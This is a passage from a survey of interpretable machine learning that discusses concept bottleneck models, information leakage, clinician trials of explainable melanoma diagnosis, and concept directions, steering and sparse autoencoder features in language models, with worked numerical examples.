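A user sees "white wing: 0.9", but f receives a vector of 16 numbers for this concept in the bird model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "white wings" formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each group, birds of the same species lay close together, so the vector contains information about the species as well as the wing. The researchers count this as richer meaning. They also suggest that it explains why the model tolerated a few wrong corrections, since even the vector for the wrong state helps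 f find the species. But it is a weakness for someone who wants the named concept to account for the answer.

### Side channels

A more open way to handle an incomplete list is to add a second path from the picture to the answer:

ŷ = f(ĉ, s(x))

Here s(x) is a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that f uses alongside the concept scores. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of a vector predicted from the picture. If "hooked beak" and "green wing" are not enough to tell two species apart, the side channel can supply the missing detail, such as a ring around the eye.

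Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a side channel may respond to the concepts already on the list as well as to missing details, so nobody can cleanly correct just one of those concepts. Suppose that, for the earlier photograph with the hooked beak, a side channel adds −2.5 to the answer score because it also gets the beak wrong. The probability before the correction is 0.05. Setting the beak to 1 raises the answer score only to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the model still rejects the species even though the birder is right.

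Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in experiments that bottlenecks with extra unlabelled units (hybrid models) were accurate, but that correcting the models' concepts had little effect on their answers.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes to weaken the side channel with dropout, which switches off a random share of its units at each training step. This slows down learning in the side channel, so f has more reason to use the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* also measures how well this works with the ratio

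CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s)

where φ_c and φ_s are the contributions of the concepts and of the side channel to the model's predictive power. If the concepts contribute 0.6 and the side channel 0.2, the ratio is 0.75. Models with almost no dropout fell below the threshold that the researchers had set for an interpretable model. With a dropout rate of 0.1, models fell below it once about 40% of the concepts were missing from the list. With a complete list, less dropout was necessary. The ratio is a useful warning, but it is an average over many examples, and the side channel may still decide a particular one.

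### A test with dermatologists

Medical images account for about half of the research on models with built-in explanations, according to *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Far fewer studies have tested such models with doctors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 116 clinicians.

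Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 close-up photographs of melanomas and of nevi, which are ordinary moles. They chose from a fixed list of characteristics, such as "grey patterns" or "only one pattern and only one colour", and marked where each one was. The network learned to predict the characteristics, and training also rewarded it when its heatmaps overlapped with the marked regions. If the network detects at least two characteristics of melanoma, the diagnosis is melanoma. This is a concept bottleneck with a very simple f. Its accuracy on the test pictures, averaged over melanomas and nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

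The labels have a weakness because the dermatologists knew each diagnosis when they labelled the picture and were asked to explain it. They may therefore have found characteristics they would otherwise have missed. One item on the list, "melanoma simulator", means a nevus that looks like a melanoma, so it contains the diagnosis, much as "looks healthy" did for the sick birds. It was the network's most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians disagreed with it.

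In the study's three phases, the clinicians diagnosed pictures first without the network's help, then with its diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation named the characteristics and outlined them on the picture.

| Phase | Clinicians' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The diagnosis clearly helped. The further gain from the explanation was small enough that it could be due to chance (P = 0.34). Yet with explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% on average and their trust in the system's decisions by 18%, both statistically significant increases.

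More trust in the system is good only when its diagnosis is correct. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This difference may also be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors. Clinicians with more experience of this kind of image gained somewhat more from the explanations, perhaps because they knew the vocabulary.

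In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that explanations improved accuracy. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 pictures. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added (P = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that it helped to show only the most confident explanation and to ask only for a diagnosis.

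Everyone saw the same pictures twice, at least two weeks apart, and always with the explanations the second time, so practice could account for part of the gain. Half of the pictures showed melanomas, a far higher share than a doctor would see in a clinic, and the researchers call for studies in real clinical settings.

The 2024 version of the network could learn only from pictures with labelled characteristics, which limited its accuracy on new pictures. For the follow-up, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis and also trained it on pictures without those labels. The same network now produces both the diagnosis and the characteristics, but no rule connects them. Koh and colleagues had tried this arrangement on birds, where it had the lowest error of all their models, 0.162. But they noted that changing a concept in such a model does not change its answer, so a dermatologist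 who rejects "grey patterns" in the newer system will see the same diagnosis.

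## Do concepts built in by training mean what their names say?

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the answer predictor receives only the concept scores, so the answer has to depend on them. But an explanation that cites "curved beak" is reliable only to the extent that the score with that name represents that concept. The score may contain information beyond the concept, a problem called leakage. For instance, it may always be slightly higher for one species with a curved beak than for another. The network may also compute the score from something other than the beak, in which case the score is not grounded.

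### Leakage about the answer and between concepts

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains leakage with the example of cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so nobody could tell them apart by these two concepts. But a network might give cats 0.97 for "fur" and 0.94 for "tail", and give dogs the reverse. Every score is correctly close to 1, but the answer predictor can still identify the animal by checking which score is higher.

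Mutual information puts a number on this. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and H(Y | A) for the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Then

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

If cats and dogs are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. The true label for "fur" is "present" for every animal, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and I(C; Y) = 0. The score for "fur" is 0.97 for cats and 0.94 for dogs, so it removes the uncertainty, and I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit.

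Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage by such comparisons:

- **Leakage about the answer:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score for concept i contains more information about the answer than the true label does.
- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for concept i contains more information about concept j than the true label of concept i does.

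Some shared information is legitimate. If most birds with red wings also have crests, an accurate "red wing" score will help predict crests. Only information beyond what this correlation explains counts as leakage.

The inequalities compare amounts, so they can miss a score that has lost information about its own concept and gained other information instead. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the scores add to the true labels:

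I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They train one classifier to predict the answer from the labels, and another to predict it from the labels and scores together. For each classifier, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer, estimates how much uncertainty about the answer remains. If the first classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/2, the estimates are 2 bits and 1 bit, and the estimated leakage is the difference, 1 bit. In simulations with known leakage, the estimate mostly moved in the right direction. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, so the result also depends on how good the two classifiers are.

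This measure of leakage is 0 for every model on CUB with class-level labels, because the 112 true concept labels already identify the species, so H(y | c) is 0. This includes a model that recognises the species first and then looks up its concepts. Detecting that fault requires tests of grounding.

### How two irrelevant scores predict parity

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both labels were therefore "no" for every picture, and because odd and even digits were equally common, predicting parity from the labels could be only 50% accurate. The concept predictor was trained first, without any information about parity. A second network, trained to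 predict parity from the two concept scores, was right 69% of the time.

This happens because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". With the logistic function, a picture 4 units on the "no" side scores 0.018 and a picture 6 units away scores 0.002. Both scores clearly mean "not a 4", but the second network can tell them apart. In the experiment, the "is a 4" score roughly followed the main direction in which the digit pictures vary (correlation −0.72). A picture's position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

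Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, constructed a simpler case with four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters, so a network learns to score points by their height. Applying the logistic function to the height of each cluster's centre gives these scores:

| Concept | Answer | Height | Score |
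|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A | −2 | 0.12 |
| Absent | B | −1 | 0.27 |
| Present | A | 1 | 0.73 |
| Present | B | 2 | 0.88 |

The concept doesn't help predict the answer, because A and B are equally common with and without it. But all four scores differ, and a classifier given such scores was right 85.6% of the time. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 49.5%. In their version of the parity task, which leaves out threes and fours, rounding reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%.

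Joint training, unlike the training in these experiments, rewards the concept predictor for leaking. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the effect by training knee x-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting severity from the radiologist's label for that concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A unit named "bone spur" that predicts severity this well must carry information about much more than bone spurs. The test is somewhat harsh on joint training, because the researchers kept the weight per concept the same, so a model with one concept had only a tenth of the usual total weight on concepts. Independently trained models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close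 to those from the radiologist's labels.

Mahinpei and colleagues found the same when they left out a concept on purpose. In their artificial task, the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are present. Any two of the concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, someone who knows only those two has to guess, so they can be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with labels for only two concepts was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its scores also ranked an example with the third concept above one without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

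Even when all three concepts had labels, each concept's score predicted the other two with above 60% accuracy, which is better than chance. The concepts were independent, so each score was leaking information about the others. The researchers also gave the model a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it.

### Which part of the picture a score depends on

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual concepts on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" left out the legs with all three methods they tried. Independently trained models had the same problem, so joint training can't be the only cause. Class-level labels are a more likely cause, because a model can learn to predict them from any cue to the species. These are only a few examples, not a measurement of how often the problem occurs, and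 the researchers suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* summarises later, more systematic tests. CUB records where each body part is, so Huang and colleagues could check whether a concept's map peaked near the right part. For most concepts in standard bottlenecks it did not, whichever of eight underlying networks was used. When Raman and colleagues masked parts of the picture, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one. Jeon and colleagues deleted the concept's region altogether, and the scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87–90% of their value.

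Some of this insensitivity is reasonable. A birder who recognises a cardinal knows that its wings are red even if a branch hides them. But the birder has then inferred the wing colour from the species, and can't also give that colour as a reason for identifying the bird as a cardinal.

### Where the species information comes from

The CUB audit tested whether the concept scores shown to users can explain a model's answers. It trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. A concept embedding model trained on class-level labels correctly identified 76.9% of the test birds, and the classifier identified 69.7%. A classifier given the model's internal concept vectors reached 75.0%, so most of the missing information was in the vectors, which users do not see. The gap was wider with per-image labels, where the model reached 67.5% and the classifier using only its scores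 reached 52.2%.

An ordinary jointly trained bottleneck also had a gap, 72.6% against 69.0%, although its answer predictor has no other source of information. The audit suggests that differences in training explain part of this gap. If so, they may also explain part of the gap for concept embeddings.

69.7% is below the model's accuracy but far above the 37.5% that the audit obtained from the workers' own labels. To find out how the extra information enters the scores, the researchers trained bottlenecks in which each concept score depends only on the small square patch of the picture that best matches the concept. They trained these models on concepts only and then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the scores.

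| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the first row therefore seems to come from outside any single patch. Accuracy also drops from 72% to 43% because the patch models recognise the concepts themselves less well, and very small patches can't contain a whole wing pattern. The audit acknowledges that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

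The other comparisons hold the patch size fixed. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model made its concept scores better at identifying bird species (accuracy rose from 43% to 55%) but worse at detecting the concepts they are named after (accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%).

Another route for species information is the size of the activations. In a standard bottleneck, the score for concept i is

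sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θᵢ

where a is the vector of activations, wᵢ is the concept's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. A longer a makes all the positive scores larger at once, even if it matches none of the concepts any better. In a standard model, the length of a correlated with the number of concepts at their maximum (r = 0.575). The patch models use only the cosine, which closes this route.

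### Wings predicted from heads

In a patch model, one can also see exactly which patch produced a score. The audit counted a score as correctly placed if the distance from its patch to the right body part was within 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird. With class-level labels, 80% of the scores for head concepts were correctly placed, compared with only 18% of those for body concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Heads differ a great deal between species, so under these labels a distinctive head reliably predicts the label "red wing".

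Per-image labels weakened this shortcut. The figures were then 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Restricting a score to a small patch limits how much of the image it can depend on, but the labels determine which patch that is.

In the last test, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet in 19.4% of cases the blurring made the model predict a different species, and a user would see nearly the same explanation for it.

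When a probability is close to 1, a large change inside the model can have little effect on it. If the unbounded score behind the probability falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. The test therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the part, but a user sees and corrects the probability, not the score.

The patch model responded more strongly. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when a random area was blurred. But blurring a head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135, as one would expect if many of the scores for other parts depend on the head.

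### Yes-or-no concepts

Leakage depends on small differences between scores, so an obvious remedy is to remove those differences. Havasi and colleagues call a concept "hard" if the answer predictor receives only yes or no, and "soft" if it receives a probability. Their hard model learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. For a new picture, it draws 200 lists of yes-or-no values according to the concept probabilities, predicts an answer from each list, and averages the predictions.

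Drawing each concept separately can produce lists that describe no possible bird. If a wing is either red or rufous and the model gives each colour a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the lists will contain both colours and another quarter neither. The researchers therefore also built an autoregressive version, which draws the concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Once it has drawn "red", it can give "rufous" a very low probability.

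Their results on CUB use a strict measure of concept accuracy, the share of photographs for which all 112 concepts are right at once:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model named the species correctly for 82.1% of the photographs but almost never got every concept right. When the researchers corrected concepts, the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse, while the hard models improved. Hard concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy much, although the comparison slightly favors the hard models because they had a two-layer answer predictor and the soft models had a linear one.

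The researchers report that the autoregressive model took about 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. Rounding concept scores can also discard useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a task in which one class consists of examples whose concept is truly ambiguous, so uncertainty about the concept is evidence for the class. A model with rounded scores was right 51.9% of the time. They then ran the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, rounded each result and averaged the rounded results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the parity task stayed at chance.

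Hard (yes-or-no) concepts also limit leakage less reliably as their number grows. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of digit pictures, and even yes-or-no values for these meaningless concepts predicted parity better as more were added. On CUB, 112 yes-or-no values are more than enough to identify 200 species. In the CUB audit, rounding the scores of the concept embedding model trained on class-level labels barely changed the species accuracy recoverable from them, from 69.7% to 69.5%. With per-image labels, it fell from 52.2% to 38.8%. So rounding helps when the labels describe the individual picture, but it can't correct a "red wing" score that depends on the head.

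### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each unit to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, so a single unit could in principle encode the whole image. Their method keeps the scores continuous and penalises anything in them that the label can't account for.

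Their remedy gives every yes-or-no concept two target values, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Write zⱼ for the unit's value and tⱼ for its target. Leaving out constants, the loss is

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C(zⱼ, cⱼ) + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

The last term pulls all pictures with the same label towards the same value. If cats and dogs both have fur, both should have a "fur" value of 3. The method also adds random noise to each unit, so the answer predictor can't use tiny differences. A larger γ makes the restriction stricter.

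To test this, the researchers left some attributes out of the concept list and measured what share of the uncertainty about them the units removed beyond what the concept labels removed. On Shapes3D, a dataset of artificial scenes, this share fell from 18.1% in an ordinary bottleneck to 0 with the strongest penalty. Task accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, because the remaining concepts have little to do with the shape the model must name, so most of the original accuracy had come from leaked information.

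On photographs, both the benefit and the drawback were smaller. The strongest penalty reduced leaked information from 3.8% to 2.4% on CUB, a difference within the variation between measurements, and from 18.5% to 17.6% on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. Task accuracy on CUB fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, while average concept accuracy hardly changed (96.3% and 95.8%). Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all extra information is difficult when pictures vary a lot. But they found that corrections worked better with the penalty, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its error.

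The penalty, like rounding, measures a score against its label. If the labels allow a network to predict wings from heads, the network can reach both target values perfectly without using information from the wings.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the paper on concept embedding models, thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The argument has four steps:

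1. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so the picture contains information about the answer that the concepts lack: I(Y; X | C) > 0.
2. A model restricted to the concepts can't use this information, and the resulting loss of accuracy makes it impractical.
3. A useful model therefore has to let extra information reach the answer predictor.
4. With suitable training, this information does not stop people from correcting the model through its concepts.

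The first step is hard to dispute, because the bird, knee and skin collections lack many concepts. For the second step, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as good as the bottleneck's.

The third step is less controversial than it sounds, because Espinosa Zarlenga counts a separate side channel as a form of leakage. Havasi and colleagues set out to prevent leakage, but they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables when the concepts are incomplete. Their model can average out these variables when a user needs an answer based only on the named concepts. Both accept that extra information is sometimes necessary, and they differ mainly on whether it may share a representation with a named concept.

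The fourth step depends on what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Suppose that each concept's representation has a part C̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ, and let R stand for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything about the answer that the concepts leave out.
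- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the concepts except i. What a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes.

To encourage this, training adds a loss on the answer computed with every concept set to its true value. The answer predictor must then work well with correct concepts, as in independent training, but can also use the remainders. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value a correction supplies is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. The experiments fit this hypothesis. When trained this way, hybrid models that had hardly responded to corrections became more accurate with each one.

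The weights of the answer predictor support the same conclusion. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent bottleneck. The two lists shared 4.31 units on average, even though the hybrid had 522 units. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

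This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as an ordinary bottleneck does, but not that those concepts explain its answers. The hybrid's 26-point gain in accuracy comes from unnamed units, and 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. That reply doesn't distinguish explaining the right answer from explaining the model's answer. The concepts in a bottleneck without leakage can't account for every correct answer, but they do account for the answers the model gives, including the wrong ones.

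### When a correct correction does harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, weakens the fourth step. It proves that a correction can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Suppose a model has to predict whether a bird's beak is curved, and its "curved beak" score is wrong for one bird in ten. A side channel gives the answer predictor one more unit, which is 1 when the score is wrong and 0 otherwise. The predictor can learn to reverse the score whenever this unit is 1, which makes every answer right. If a birder then corrects a wrong score, the unit is still 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the answer wrong. Correcting every wrong score therefore raises the error rate from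 0% to 10%.

Both conditions hold in this example. The concept determines the answer, so the side channel can add nothing, and once the unit is known, the beak score gives the same 1 bit about the answer as the true label. The conditions describe what information is present and where, but not how the answer predictor responds when someone changes one part and leaves the other alone.

Training with fully corrected concepts would remove this fault, because it penalises errors that remain after the correction. But few users will check every concept, and the training loss doesn't measure how a model performs when, for example, only three of 50 concepts are corrected. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on CUB with 80 sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and compared the average loss after each step with the loss before any correction.

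With the full-correction loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the model was worse at some point along the way than it had been with no corrections. The researchers then added a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

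The 91.2% overstates the harm, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any point, by any amount. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 with the full-correction loss and 0.0004 with both losses. In models trained with neither, correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198. An average over many birds can still hide a serious error on one. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species, which is the situation benign leakage is meant for.

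The simulated user in these tests corrected concepts in random order and always supplied the recorded label. A radiologist would more likely start with the findings that look wrong or matter most. Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work.

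## Do models that read text still need labelled concepts?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so if an explanation cites the word "terrible" in a review, anyone can check that the word is there. But many of the concepts people want to use can't be identified just by looking for particular words. "Great, another delay" is sarcastic but doesn't mention sarcasm. A chemistry textbook can use the word "toxic" on every page and contain no insults. Whether a sentence is false depends on facts about the world as well as on its wording.

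Properties such as sarcasm belong to a whole text, and a thousand texts can be sorted into two piles in as many ways as a thousand photographs can. Someone still has to specify which sorting "sarcastic" refers to. This is easier for text than for images, because a language model can process a written definition of sarcasm and people can write contrasting examples quickly. Changing "Great, another delay" to "Sadly, there is another delay" takes a few seconds, and writers edited the restaurant reviews in CEBaB in much the same way. Generating examples with a language model costs even less. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of less than $0.00006 per example, so 144 examples of a concept cost less than one cent. However, these examples provide surrogate labels, which are only as good as the generating model's representation of the concept.

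### A direction from pairs of texts

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. In most current models, this vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that differ come later. In "Great, another delay", the activations at "Great" can't reflect the sarcasm, which only becomes clear from the words that follow. Researchers therefore combine the scores of all the tokens into one score for the text.

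The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means, which works for texts as it does for pictures. Suppose that a layer has two activations and that people have written two pairs of texts:

| Topic | Sincere | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Food | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |

The sarcastic texts average (2, 3.5) and the sincere ones (0, 2.5), so the difference is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. The dot product with this vector gives scores of 0.45 and 1.79 for the sincere texts and 2.68 and 4.02 for the sarcastic ones.

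The pairs matter because each topic appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. If all the sarcastic texts were about food and all the sincere ones about trains, the difference would be (2, 5) − (0, 1) = (2, 4). A sincere text about food would then score higher than a sarcastic one about trains.

Steering adds a multiple of the same vector to the activations while the model generates text. Adding 2.24 times the vector to (0, 1) gives (2, 2), the activations of the sarcastic text about trains. If the output then becomes sarcastic, the direction affects what the model generates.

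### Labelled directions and unlabelled features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen out of many thousands. The directions are called features. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc), x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

where z contains the strength of each feature and σ sets weak ones to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Jørgensen and Hansen regard the result as a set of probes without known labels. A language model usually names each feature afterwards by looking at texts that activate it.

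AxBench compares such features with directions learned from labelled texts. Wu and colleagues used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from a published list of feature names. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary texts for contrast. The test texts also included harder examples that used a related word in another sense, such as a savings bank for a concept about river banks.

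The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To test steering, the researchers pushed the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

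| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the listed name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting means asking a model in words, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, uses labelled texts to train a single direction for both detection and steering.

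Labelled directions clearly did better than features with automatic names. But when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders had usually learned a suitable direction, and much of the problem was finding it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names are partly responsible, since they tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however.

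The probe matched the difference of means at detecting concepts but was less than half as effective at steering. Pahde and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, where a classifier's direction was good for recognising a concept but poor for changing the network's behaviour.

Counting words, without any language model, scored 0.914 on the detection test, which suggests that the test is fairly easy. Many of the concepts may come close to being words, and GPT-4o-mini's texts may differ in vocabulary from Gemma's. So high scores on this test are weak evidence that these methods can detect sarcasm.

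Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better steering from autoencoder features by naming them with labelled data. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then matched the feature with the tags it predicted best. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, excluded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Skipping the check for an effect on the output made little difference, so features chosen only for correlating with a tag often influenced the output too.

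This result does not quite reverse AxBench's ranking, because the concepts were different. The method selects the tags that the autoencoder represents best, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. The result is better evidence for using labels than for doing without them. However, the tags are incomplete, because users often leave out secondary topics. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe but lack the tag "Europe".

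### Bottlenecks for text

Concept bottlenecks also work for text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, trained language models to classify texts much as Label-free CBM classifies pictures. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A sentence embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, replaces CLIP and scores every training text for every concept. Training then adjusts both the language model and the added concept layer. The main new step is an automatic correction before training, which sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept was listed for a class other than the text's own.

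The largest dataset had 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, so labelling it with a language model would take about 267 million queries if each query covered one text and one concept. The embedding model took about 1.6 hours to label the dataset.

With the correction, accuracy was close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model, for instance 98.1% against 97.8% on Yelp reviews and 94.5% against 95.1% on news topics. Without it, accuracy fell to 93.1% and 90.1%. But the correction uses each text's true class to produce the concept labels. If a negative review complains about the price and praises the lobster, its training label for "amazing flavours" is zero, because that concept is on the list for positive reviews. The labels therefore partly encode the answer, like the detector labels that depend on a bird's species.

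Crowd workers rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated the unit most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a bottleneck trained on a language model's labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. These ratings measure whether a name is plausible for a unit's strongest examples, although Sun and colleagues call this faithfulness.

A better test was to remove the unit "overpriced" from the Yelp model. This changed the model's answer from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews, and a separate language model classified 79% of these as describing something as overpriced. So the answers depended on the unit, mostly in reviews where the concept applied. In the other 21%, the unit may have responded to something else, or the second model may have failed to detect the complaint.

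Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unnamed units. To keep information about the concepts out of these units, they trained a classifier to predict the concepts from them, and trained the units to make that prediction fail. They then raised the value of one concept and checked whether the model wrote a text of that kind. It did so 85% of the time for four news topics and 76% for 14 encyclopedia categories, compared with 52% and 21% when the units were not trained against the classifier.

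The named units in these models were just the datasets' classes, so they can explain why a text is about sport but not why it contains a particular sentence. In a chatbot version, one unit identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting other units made the responses benign or toxic as intended about 91% of the time.

### Text and pictures together

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, March 2026) describes a bottleneck for examples that combine text with a picture. In the main dataset, the model must assign a news summary and its photograph to one of four sections: sports, music, food or technology. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts. CLIP scored the photographs for each concept, a sentence embedding model scored the summaries, and the sum of the two scores was the concept label.

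Their model, f-CBM, adds a penalty on leakage to the usual training. For concept i, it is

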